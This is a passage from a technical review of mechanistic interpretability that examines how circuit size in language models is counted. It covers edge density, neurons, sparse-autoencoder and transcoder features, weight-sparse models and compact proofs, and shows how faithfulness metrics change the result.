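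These results are about the worst case, so they don't show that the smallest IOI circuit in GPT-2 small is hard to find. A lucky search might already have found it, but nobody could tell from the output of ACDC, EAP-IG or Edge Pruning, because none of them proves that every smaller subgraph fails. A faithful circuit with 3 per cent of the edges shows that 3 per cent is enough under that particular test, which sets an upper limit on the smallest size but no lower limit. Edge Pruning lowered the upper limit for IOI when it matched ACDC's faithfulness with 1.2 per cent of the edges instead of 3.2, and a better search could lower it again.

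Which circuit counts as smallest also depends on how faithful it must be. The two CodeLlama circuits that Bhaskar and colleagues found share 653 edges. With only those edges intact, the model answered 72.5 per cent of the instruction prompts correctly, compared with 79.25 per cent for the 1,041-edge circuit.

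## What edge density measures and what it leaves out

A circuit with a low edge density can still run through most of a network's components, so the percentage alone doesn't show that the circuit uses only a small part of the network. Edge density is the number of edges in the circuit divided by the number in the full graph. The first number depends on how faithful the circuit has to be, and the second depends on how the researcher draws the graph. Neither measures how many heads, MLP blocks or weights the circuit's edges involve.

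### The denominator

GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M both have 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block. The graph of GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, but the graph Bayat Makou and colleagues use for Pythia-160M has 11,467.

Almost all of the difference is a matter of convention. The Pythia graph merges the query, key and value inputs of each head, so an earlier component sends one edge to a head instead of three. This accounts for 20,880 of the missing edges. The other 144 reflect a real difference in architecture: Pythia runs the heads and the MLP block of a layer in parallel, so the block doesn't read the heads of its own layer. With the layers numbered from 0, each of the 13 components in layer $i$ reads from $1 + 13i$ earlier nodes, and the output reads from 157:

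$$\sum_{i=0}^{11} 13\,(1 + 13i) + 157 = 11{,}310 + 157 = 11{,}467.$$

Suppose a search of this graph keeps 1,000 edges, all of them into heads, which gives a density of 8.7 per cent. Separating each head's three inputs again gives the Pythia graph 32,347 edges and the same circuit between 1,000 and 3,000, depending on how many of the three inputs matter for each connection. The circuit's density could then be anywhere from 3.1 to 9.3 per cent, although the model and the behaviour are the same.

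### Density in larger models

Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on the five Pythia models for copying and also for subject–verb agreement, where the model must choose "is" or "are" to match the subject although a nearer noun has the opposite number. Multiplying their average densities for copying by the size of each graph gives the approximate number of edges:

| Model | Layers × heads | Edges in graph | Copying: density | Copying: edges | Copying: edges per component in the model | Agreement: edges |
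|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 × 8 | 1,324 | 30.9% | 410 | 7.6 | 30 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 × 12 | 11,467 | 12.3% | 1,410 | 9.0 | 99 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 × 16 | 80,581 | 4.4% | 3,550 | 8.7 | 133 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 × 8 | 10,009 | 9.1% | 910 | 6.3 | 151 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 × 16 | 80,581 | 2.8% | 2,260 | 5.5 | 386 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the copying circuit's edge density falls by a factor of 11, even though its number of edges rises by a factor of 5.5, because the full graph has 61 times as many edges. If every component took input from a fixed number of earlier ones, the circuit's edges would grow in proportion to the number of components, while the graph's edges would grow roughly with the square of that number, so density would fall automatically. The copying circuits come close to this pattern, with between 5.5 and 9 edges per component in the model, a narrow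 range compared with the elevenfold drop in density.

Graph size also explains why the billion-parameter model seems like an outlier. It has fewer layers and heads than the 410-million-parameter model, so its 910 edges make up a larger share of a much smaller graph.

A fairer comparison is between the models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, because their graphs are the same size. The larger one keeps 36 per cent fewer edges for copying, but this is weak evidence that larger models do the job more compactly, because Bayat Makou and colleagues pruned it with a threshold 2.5 times as high and the resulting circuit matches its model less well. On the prompts they used to choose the thresholds, that circuit's KL divergence was 0.50, compared with 0.29 for the smaller model's circuit. When both models had the higher threshold, ACDC kept about 2,100 edges in each. On the agreement task,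 the larger model's circuit has nearly three times as many edges as the smaller model's.

The task affects circuit size much more than these differences between models do. Copying circuits have 6 to 27 times as many edges as agreement circuits in the same model. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, since agreement only requires the right verb to score higher than one alternative, not the whole vocabulary. The choice of words also has some effect. In the largest model, the copying circuit had 3.2 per cent of the edges for prompts with rare words and 2.5 per cent for prompts with the most common ones, though circuits found with one set of words mostly work on the others.

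### Few edges can involve many components

In GPT-2 small, 168 edges (0.5 per cent of the total) are enough to put every head and every MLP block on a path from the input to the output. One way is to draw 12 parallel chains, each passing through one head per layer, and insert the MLP blocks into them. Each of the 156 components then needs one incoming edge, and the output needs 12. A circuit with 2 or 3 per cent of the edges can therefore include every head and MLP block in the network.

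DiscoGP, the method that learns masks for both weights and edges, shows how far real circuits go in this direction. An early description of it, by Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, reports separate densities for weights, nodes and edges. The nodes are finer than heads: each head counts as four (query, key, value and output). All of these results are for GPT-2 small with everything outside the circuit set to zero:

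| Behaviour | What the method pruned | Weights kept | Nodes kept | Edges kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical agreement | Weights and edges | 3.08% | 16.9% | 2.98% | 98.0% |
| IOI | Weights and edges | 1.79% | 17.3% | 2.03% | 100% |
| Factual questions | Weights and edges | 3.25% | 80.8% | 2.09% | 98.5% |
| IOI | Edges only | not pruned | 19.0% | 2.97% | 100% |
| IOI | Weights only | 1.87% | 93.6% | not pruned | 98.4% |

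The IOI and factual circuits have almost the same edge density, but the IOI circuit uses about a sixth of the nodes and the factual circuit four-fifths. Factual prompts such as "The capital city of Canada is" seem to draw on components throughout the network, with only a few connections to each. Edge density alone does not show that the IOI behaviour is concentrated in fewer components.

The last row shows the opposite problem. A method that prunes only weights can get rid of 98 per cent of them and still leave nearly every node in use. (Where the table here has "not pruned", the original gives 100 per cent. This means only that the method had no masks of that kind. A removed node takes its edges and weights with it, so the share actually in use is lower.)

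Which of two behaviours needs more of the network can also depend on whether edges or weights are counted. In *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) found a circuit for gender agreement of reflexive pronouns ("himself" or "herself") that used 3.88 per cent of the edges and 1.58 per cent of the weights. Their circuit for agreement between a determiner and an irregular noun with an adjective in between used more of the edges, 6.22 per cent, but only 0.50 per cent of the weights, about a third as many as the pronoun circuit.

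Edge density doesn't measure how many of a model's weights a circuit's components hold, or how many of those weights the task needs. MLP blocks are easy to overlook in edge counts, because most edges in GPT-2 small lead into heads, but each block has twice as many weights as the 12 heads in its layer combined. The IOI circuit that Yu and colleagues found by pruning edges alone still included all 12 blocks. Its components therefore hold at least two-thirds of the weights in the model's layers, even though the circuit has only 3 per cent of the edges. Most of those weights can't be essential to the task, since pruning weights and edges together kept only 1.79 per cent of them. An edge also carries a component's whole output, a vector of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, and *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* criticises methods that stop at heads and MLP blocks for missing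 the finer structure inside them.

### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

Edge density is also misleading if the test kept more edges than the circuit contains. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the edges that the search selected, from source-level evaluation, which keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected outgoing edge.

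Take a small network with components A and B in its first layer and C and D in its second. Every component reads from the input and from all components in earlier layers, and the output reads from the input and all four components, which makes 13 edges. Suppose the model gets the right answer only if the output receives the real signals from both A and C, but the search returns three edges: input to A, A to C, and C to output.

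An edge-level test corrupts the value carried by the edge from A to the output. The circuit fails, which correctly shows that this edge is missing from it. A source-level test keeps all the outgoing edges of the input, A and C, including the missing one, so the circuit passes. A researcher might then report a faithful circuit with 3 of 13 edges (23 per cent), although the test left 9 of the 13 intact (69 per cent).

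The gap can be far larger in a real model. In GPT-2 small, a three-edge circuit can run from the input to a head in layer 0, then to the last MLP block and on to the output. A source-level test of this circuit would leave 855 edges intact, because the input and the early head write to so many later components. If the circuit were instead the 168 edges that connect every component, the test would restore all 32,491 edges and so run the full model. Chen and colleagues avoid this by letting information flow only through selected edges.

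Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the effect on copying. They searched each model with five sets of prompts that differed in how common the words were, and kept the edges that appeared in the circuits for all five. This shared core had an accuracy of 0.12 to 0.62 at edge level, depending on the model, and 0.51 to 0.99 at source level. The increase from edge level to source level was 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest.

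These figures are for a core that leaves out many useful edges, so source-level scores of finished circuits aren't necessarily inflated by the same amount. In the four larger models, the full circuits had edge-level accuracies of 0.88 to 0.96, so their source-level scores couldn't be much higher. The greater danger is that a source-level test makes an unfinished circuit look finished, and the researcher then publishes its low edge density.

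Testing whole components is valid as long as the size and the score describe the same set of edges, as in the MIB benchmark.

### Size–faithfulness curves

One search gives a single edge count and a single faithfulness score. Suppose a circuit with 3 per cent of the edges recovers 85 per cent of the model's score. The first 0.5 per cent of the edges might recover 80 per cent, with the rest adding almost nothing. Or faithfulness might stay near zero until the circuit reaches 2.8 per cent, because the behaviour depends on having nearly all of those edges at once. These would be very different findings about the network, and only a curve of faithfulness against circuit size can distinguish them.

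Unlike a single point, a curve also lets readers compare two models at the same faithfulness, or two methods at the same size, regardless of where each researcher decided to stop. In Yu and colleagues' IOI results, DiscoGP's accuracy stays almost perfect until only about 1 per cent of the edges and 15 per cent of the nodes remain. The 2.03 per cent in the table is therefore about twice the share of edges needed by that standard. ACDC's accuracy falls much sooner as its circuits shrink, but this test used zeros, while ACDC searches with corrupted values.

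As with copying in Pythia, a curve that rises late can also be the result of a weak search.

### Circuits for a single prompt

*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) reports a late curve that came from the method. Wu and Barez look for a circuit that explains how a model answers a single prompt, which they call a query circuit. Their main model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, whose graph has 386,713 edges, and many of their prompts came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.

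They first had to change the measure of faithfulness. The normalised score $f$ used in MIB divides by the difference between the model's scores on the clean and corrupted prompts. For a single question this difference can be tiny. On one marketing question the model scored −0.04 and −0.16, while a 5,000-edge circuit scored 0.10, so $f$ came out at 2.15. With values like this, a curve for a single question jumps around too much to read. Wu and Barez therefore use

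$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min(|1 - f|,\, 1),$$

where NDF stands for normalised deviation faithfulness. It counts overshooting and undershooting equally and always lies between 0 and 1. On the marketing question it is 0, because the circuit missed the model's score by more than the whole difference between the two prompts.

The circuits that EAP-IG found for individual MMLU questions needed about 200,000 edges, or 51.7 per cent of the graph, to reach an average NDF of 0.6. Taken at face value, this would mean answering such a question involves about half of the model's connections.

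Wu and Barez suspected that the edge scores were noisy. They had GPT-4o write nine paraphrases of each question, ran EAP-IG on all ten versions, and built ten circuits of the same size. Then they tested each circuit on the original question and kept the most faithful one. These circuits needed only 5,000 edges, or 1.3 per cent of the model's edges, to reach an average NDF of 0.6, which means that the circuit's score differed from the model's by an average of 40 per cent of the difference between the scores on the clean and corrupted prompts. Averaging the edge scores over the ten versions didn't help, so the gain came from trying several circuits.

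The reported circuit was the best of ten, chosen by the same score that was reported, which would raise the result even if the circuits were random. In a check on astronomy questions, the best of ten random circuits stayed near 0.2 until it had more than 50,000 edges. Selection therefore explains only a small part of the reported 0.6, though 0.2 is a better baseline than 0.

The 1.3 per cent of edges in the circuit relate the question to the four options, which is only part of answering the question. In the corrupted prompt, Wu and Barez replaced the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" but left the options in place, so the other 98.7 per cent of edges could still carry information about the options.

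The edge density figure also describes the circuit for only one question. Circuits for different questions may use different edges, so the ability to answer MMLU questions in general could involve a much larger share of the network. Even circuits that explain the same answer can differ a lot. For one IOI prompt in GPT-2 small, Wu and Barez compared seven 500-edge circuits: one from the prompt itself, five from paraphrases, and one from a combined set of 1,000 IOI prompts. Only 66 edges appeared in all seven.

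In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 1,592,881 edges, a 5,000-edge circuit reached an average NDF of 0.4. The density fell from 1.3 to 0.3 per cent because the model has more edges in total. The circuit itself had the same number of edges as before and was less faithful.

### Circuits that distinguish token positions

In an ordinary graph, an edge is either in the circuit at every token of the prompt or not in it. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* uses a graph of about 590,000 edges that represents each token position separately, so a circuit can include an edge at some positions and not others. The graph also has edges between positions, because attention heads move information from one token to another. Its size depends on the length of the prompt.

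A circuit with 1,000 of these edges has a density of 0.17 per cent. If each edge belongs to a different connection between components, the same circuit has 1,000 of the 32,491 ordinary edges, or 3.1 per cent. The first figure is smaller because each connection is needed at only one token, not because fewer components take part.

Separating the positions also changes which edges a search finds. Methods that ignore position often add up an edge's scores over all tokens, and this can go wrong in two ways. If an edge scores 100 at one token and −100 at another, the total is 0 and the search discards it, despite its large effect at both. If one edge scores 2 at a single token and another scores 1.5 at each of two tokens, the second gets the higher total, although the first has the largest single effect.

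Haklay, Orgad and colleagues checked how often this matters for IOI in GPT-2 small. They ranked the edges by summing signed scores, then by summing absolute values, which can't cancel. The top 1 per cent of edges differed by 17.1 per cent between the two rankings. Rankings using the same method on different samples of prompts differed by only 3.9 per cent, so chance explains little of the change.

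Scoring each position separately produced equally faithful circuits with far fewer edges, and orders of magnitude fewer on the task of completing a year. The comparison counts an ordinary edge once for every position where it stays on, so part of the reduction comes from switching edges off at tokens where they aren't needed.

Prompts of different lengths require another choice of unit, because the fifth token of one prompt may have nothing to do with the fifth token of another. Haklay and colleagues group tokens into spans with the same role, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. They tried spans designed by people and by a language model. On the year task, people separated the first two digits of the starting year from the last two, while the language model put all four into one span unless it also received information about which tokens mattered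 most. Circuits based on the four-digit span were less faithful than those based on the human-designed spans at small sizes and more faithful at larger ones, so which design looks better depends on the circuit size used for the comparison.

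## Circuit size in neurons, learned features and sparse weights

A circuit with a very low edge density can still be too complicated to understand. In Llama-3.1-8B, each MLP block contains 14,336 neurons, so a single edge between two blocks can link any of about 205 million pairs of neurons. Several groups have tried smaller units: single neurons, features learned by a second network, and individual weights.

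### Neurons

An MLP block multiplies its input by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies the results by another matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons. Many researchers considered them a poor unit for circuits, because a network can spread one concept over many neurons and use one neuron for many concepts.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, attribute part of this reputation to earlier studies measuring the block's output, after the last matrix. Measuring the neurons themselves gave circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest that this is because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes concepts more likely to line up with single neurons. No such function acts separately on each coordinate of the output.

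Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, with prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which "have" should be more probable than "has". They scored neurons on 300 pairs of prompts per sentence type, kept the highest-scoring ones, set the rest to their average activations and tested the result on 40 new pairs. About 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference for the correct verb almost perfectly, and ablating only those neurons removed nearly all of it. They make up about 0.04 per cent of the model's 458,752 neurons.

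The result depended on the scoring method. Circuits chosen with integrated gradients needed more neurons, so Arora and colleagues switched to relevance patching (RelP), which computes gradients as if some of the model's nonlinear steps were linear. Llama's MLP blocks, for example, use the function $x\,\sigma(x)$, and RelP holds $\sigma(x)$ at its value on the current prompt. If $x = 2$, the function gives 1.76. Halving $x$ would give 0.88 in the simplified version instead of the real 0.73, and changing it to −2 would give −1.76 instead of −0.24. The simplification is exact for the current prompt and less accurate further from it. Arora and colleagues used it only to choose neurons, and tested the circuits in the original model.

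The 200 neurons are not the whole computation, because only MLP neurons were candidates in this test and the attention heads kept running. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges between neurons to recover more than 80 per cent of the model's preference. ACDC's circuits for agreement in Pythia had between 30 and 386 edges, but each of those edges joins whole heads or blocks, and the models and tests also differ.

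A person can't easily follow 200 neurons either. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues automatically found 257 neurons with high scores, a number that depends on the threshold they chose. To get a readable summary, they picked out 23 of these by hand because their descriptions looked meaningful. The 23 fall into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Changing the activity of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer.

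Researchers must also choose how to count redundant neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that recur across ten million prompts. One group has six neurons in six layers and makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. When the researchers zeroed all but four of the roughly 86,000 other MLP neurons in those layers, keeping the four because they matter on many kinds of prompt, the median KL divergence from the full model was 0.053. When they zeroed the six neurons instead, it was 4.99.

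Removing any one of the six neurons makes almost no difference. Shilov and colleagues examined 100 prompts more closely and found that two of the neurons did nearly as well as all six, with an average KL divergence of 0.07 instead of 0.06. The circuit therefore has six neurons if it should include every neuron that contributes, and two if it should be as small as possible. In both cases the attention heads and the MLP blocks in the other 26 layers kept running.

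Groups this small leave most of what the model does unexplained. With up to 128 neurons per group, Shilov and colleagues could account for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 per cent of new prompts, compared with 3 per cent for a random baseline. They could do so for at least twelve layers on 3.3 per cent of prompts. Their method covers only the last token and misses some groups, so the true share could be higher.

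Percentages of neurons and percentages of components are also hard to compare. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied models with 234 to 1,188 heads and blocks but 229,376 to 350,208 neurons, so a circuit with 10 per cent of the nodes has at most 119 components in one case and at least 22,900 neurons in the other. (They also found the neuron circuits more specific to their tasks.)

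### Sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few entries from a large dictionary. These entries are called features, and many respond to something recognisable. If $x$ is the original vector, then

$$x = b + \sum_k f_k d_k + \varepsilon,$$

where $f_k$ is how strongly feature $k$ is active, $d_k$ is its direction, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the error term, which contains everything the dictionary fails to reproduce.

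Samuel Marks and colleagues built circuits from SAE features in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. In their default set-up, which Arora and colleagues also used, an error term can count as a single node in the circuit. But a feature is one number, while an error term in Llama-3.1-8B is 4,096 numbers. A circuit with 100 features and five error terms would have 105 nodes containing 20,580 numbers, only 100 of which have an interpretation. If the researcher leaves out the error terms, the circuit is based on an approximation of the model's activity.

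Feature circuits aren't necessarily small, even when their size is counted in features. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes those of Marks and colleagues as having thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons were about as small and faithful as those made of SAE features, and neurons need no trained dictionary or error term. The number of features in a circuit also depends on the dictionary, because a larger one can split a feature into several narrower ones.

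### Attribution graphs and replacement models

A transcoder learns to imitate an MLP block by predicting the block's output from its input through a small number of active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to many later layers.

Anthropic researchers used cross-layer transcoders in 2025 to draw attribution graphs, which show how features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. The graph describes a replacement model, in which transcoder features stand in for the MLP blocks and error terms make up the difference from the original. Attention patterns stay fixed at their values for that prompt. With these parts fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple multiplication, which makes the graph readable.

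Fixing the attention patterns removes a lot of computation from the graph. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. A graph with fixed attention could show a name mover copying "Mary" to the output, but not how the model chose "Mary" over "John". Gao and colleagues list this as a weakness of attribution graphs, along with noisy general-purpose weights between features, which mean that every prompt needs its own graph. (Later work has made some progress on explaining attention.)

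Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, measured how many transcoder features a circuit needs. They used IOI and a task about completing Python documentation, in Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. Their scoring method, feature attribution patching, computes the same product as EAP for each feature at each token and sums it over all the places where the feature writes. For each prompt they kept the features with the largest scores. On IOI, the results were:

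| Features kept per prompt | Llama: KL divergence | Llama: faithfulness | Gemma: KL divergence | Gemma: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.33 | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| 200 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 400 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| 800 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

Faithfulness is normalised as in MIB, so a hundred features recover only about a third of the model's preference for the right name. The average in the last row is 0.90, but the standard deviation is 0.52, so for some prompts the circuit's preference is far from the model's. Chen, He and Mesgarani focus on circuits of up to 200 features because people struggle to understand larger ones, but circuits of that size leave out about half of the behaviour.

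The percentage depends heavily on the denominator. Llama's transcoder has 524,288 features, so 800 is at most 0.15 per cent of them. But on an average prompt only 4,188 are active (counting a feature once for each token where it is active), and 800 is 19 per cent of those. The second figure is more informative because inactive features could not have contributed anything.

Ablating features one at a time is a poor way to rank them. Chen, He and Mesgarani also tried an ACDC-style method, which replaces a single feature's activity and measures the effect. On an average prompt, only 255 features in Llama and 185 in Gemma had any effect, so the rest were ranked in random order. In Llama, going from 50 to 800 features reduced the KL divergence only from 1.26 to 1.13. They attribute the zero effects to redundancy, but redundancy would usually make an effect small rather than exactly zero, so rounding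 may also explain some of them. Gradient scores don't need a visible change in the output, so they can rank the remaining features.

Some features matter mainly in combination. In Llama, one feature responds to words starting with "J" and another to given names, and together they contribute more than the sum of their separate effects. On IOI, a version of the scoring method that ranks such features higher did as well with 50 features as the basic version did with 75. With 100 features, the two versions did almost equally well.

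### Models trained with few non-zero weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the model instead of the unit. They trained small GPT-2-style transformers on Python code, and after every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share of weights they kept fell from all of them at the start to the target level about halfway through training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. They also limited activations, allowing only about a quarter of the values at each node location to be non-zero.

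In these models, a node is a neuron, a channel of an attention head, or a place where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues learned a mask that kept as few nodes as possible while reaching a set level of performance, with all other nodes fixed at their average activity.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges. Near the input, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output, which determines the closing mark. Apart from these nine edges, the circuit's four main parts have only 32 connections to the rest of the network.

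Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole prompt. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause the model to close nested lists incorrectly. The model made this mistake even without pruning, as did dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new prompts is better evidence for an explanation than a small number of edges.

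At the same loss on the training text, the sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense models' circuits. Part of this difference follows from the definition, because the method removes nodes. Nearly every connection between nodes in a dense model has a non-zero weight, so a dense circuit has more edges than a sparse circuit with the same number of nodes.

A researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme repeated the comparison by counting nodes, in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026). The sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks with short English sentences. On the third, only some sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

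The same replication also gives reasons to distrust very small circuits. In the simplest task, the model had to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, and about ten nodes were enough. The researcher then tried a nonsensical task, in which the model had to answer "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had never learned this task, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers more than 95 per cent of the time, so pruning can evidently create a behaviour as well as isolate an existing one.

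The ten-node circuit came from setting all other nodes to zero. With average values instead, the same task needed about 100 nodes.

Layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream, also helped keep the circuits small. Suppose the full model's final vector has length 10, of which 1 points towards the right answer. Rescaling the vector to length 1 reduces that part to 0.1. If a pruned circuit's final vector has length 0.5, of which 0.2 points towards the right answer, rescaling increases that part to 0.4. The circuit then favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, although its signal before rescaling was only a fifth as large. When the researcher fixed the scaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger.

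Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. For a fixed total number of weights, making more of them zero gives smaller circuits but a less capable model. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they do not expect the approach to reach the most capable models.

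They also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned translations between the two at every layer. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark pushed the dense model towards the other mark. This suggests some correspondence between the two models, but it doesn't give the size of the dense model's circuit. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) instead splits the weight matrices of an existing model directly into sparse factors.

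Even in a sparse model, "the circuit" can refer to several graphs. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) distinguishes a compact core of neurons and attention outputs from a broader graph that includes the core and the parts that read, route and write its signals. The size of one graph is a poor predictor of the size of the other.

### Compact proofs

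All of these counts come from tests on sample prompts. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead use explanations of how a model works to prove that it reaches at least a certain accuracy over all possible inputs. They judge an explanation by the proof's length, measured as the computation needed to check it, and by how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the model's actual accuracy.

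Their models are one-layer transformers without MLP blocks that find the largest number in a list. For lists of four numbers, each between 0 and 63, the simplest proof runs the model on all $64^4$ = 16,777,216 lists. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the model works. If the model works by attending to the largest number and copying it, a shorter proof is possible. One table with 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries shows how strongly each number attracts attention from each other number, and another of the same size shows how copying a number affects each possible answer. The proof can then compute the worst case from a few such tables without running the model on every list.

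The shorter proof usually guarantees less, because it must allow for the worst case in everything it doesn't describe in detail. Suppose an explanation leaves ten small errors, each of which could shift the answer's score by up to 0.1 in either direction. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 0.2, but the proof must allow for the worst-case total of 1.0. If the right answer leads by 0.8, the model will almost always be correct, but the proof can't guarantee it. Gross and colleagues identify the build-up of such patternless errors as a key obstacle to short proofs. They were also unable to shorten much of the part about what the attention head copies.

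An ablation test can leave out the rest of the network, but a proof must limit the effect of everything the explanation omits. Proof is therefore a much stricter measure than the others, but so far it has worked only for toy models. Complete explanations of larger models remain out of reach. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully. This has proved difficult, and the team now prioritizes research that could help with safety within about 18 months.

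### What each measure rewards

A researcher who tries to make any of these numbers as small as possible can do so without finding a simpler computation:

| What is counted | What can make the number smaller | What the number leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Edges between heads and MLP blocks | Relying on a few large blocks that do much of the work | The computation inside each block |
| Neurons | Leaving attention heads or other layers running | The connections between neurons |
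| SAE or transcoder features | Moving information into error terms, or fixing attention patterns | What the dictionary misses and how attention is decided |
| Weights in a sparse model | Using zeros for the other nodes, or letting normalisation amplify weak signals | What the unpruned model does with the same nodes |
| Steps in a proof | Accepting a weaker guarantee | Nothing within the inputs it covers, but the guarantee may be too weak to be useful |

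The same number of edges can therefore describe very different amounts of computation. The nine edges of the string-closing circuit are nine individual weights, while nine edges between MLP blocks in GPT-2 small carry 6,912 numbers at every token, and the blocks they connect contain millions of weights.

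## Testing whether the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour

To test a circuit's faithfulness, researchers must choose what replaces the signals on edges outside the circuit, which prompts supply the replacements, and how to score the output. Changing any one of these choices can make the same circuit fail instead of pass.

### Three scores for one circuit

Most studies report KL divergence, the share of logit difference recovered, or answer accuracy. The share recovered is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's. Answer accuracy is how often the circuit's top answer is correct or matches the model's.

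Take a made-up model with only three tokens in its vocabulary and a prompt whose right answer is "Mary". Three possible circuits would score as follows:

| | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit of "the" | Logit difference recovered | Top answer | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 5 | 2 | 3 | 100% | Mary | 0 |
| Circuit A | 5 | 2 | 7 | 100% | the | 1.51 |
| Circuit B | 5 | 4.5 | 3 | 17% | Mary | 0.28 |
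| Circuit C | 8 | 2 | 3 | 200% | Mary | 0.31 |

Circuit A exactly matches the model's logit difference between "Mary" and "John", but it would continue the sentence with "the". Circuit B gives the right answer, though it recovers only a sixth of the logit difference. Circuit C recovers 200 per cent of it, which can happen when a circuit leaves out components that lower the right answer's logit, like the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. The KL divergence between circuit and model is about the same for B and C. The model gives "Mary" a probability of 84 per cent, while B gives it 57 per cent and C gives it 99 per cent.

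Accuracy also depends on which tokens compete. If only the two names count, circuit A is right.

Yu and colleagues argue that KL divergence over the whole vocabulary penalises a circuit for losing abilities unrelated to the task, and that a few extreme prompts can dominate an average of raw logit differences. They prefer accuracy because it most directly measures whether the circuit can do the task. But accuracy ignores the margin, so Circuit B would still count as fully right if the correct answer's lead over "John" shrank to almost nothing.

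The percentage recovered also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before dividing or the percentages are calculated for each prompt and then averaged. Suppose the model's logit difference is 6 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 4.5 and 1.5. The model's average is 3.25 and the circuit's is 3, so the circuit recovers 92 per cent. On the individual prompts it recovers 75 and 300 per cent, which average to 188 per cent. If the model is nearly undecided on some prompt, with a logit difference of 0.01, a circuit with a difference of 2 recovers 20,000 per cent on that prompt.

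Subtracting the fully ablated network's score from both the circuit's score and the model's, as MIB does, also changes the result. If the model scores 3, the circuit 2 and the fully ablated network 1, the circuit recovers 67 per cent without the subtraction and 50 per cent with it.

### How far the scores of published circuits moved

Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda had already compared some kinds of replacement and some scores. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied more of these decisions and measured how they affect published circuits. They break an ablation test down into six choices:

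- how finely the graph divides the model
- whether to replace whole nodes, single edges or complete paths from input to output
- what value to insert
- at which token positions to insert it
- whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it
- whether to do this to the circuit or to everything else

They looked at seven earlier studies and found seven different combinations.

Some similar tests of a circuit aren't equivalent. For example, one test runs the model on the clean prompt and corrupts everything outside the circuit, while another runs it on the corrupted prompt and restores the clean outputs of the circuit's components. In both tests, the circuit passes if the model gives the right answer. But in the second, components outside the circuit can receive the restored outputs and pass the clean signal on, so the right answer may depend on edges the circuit doesn't contain.

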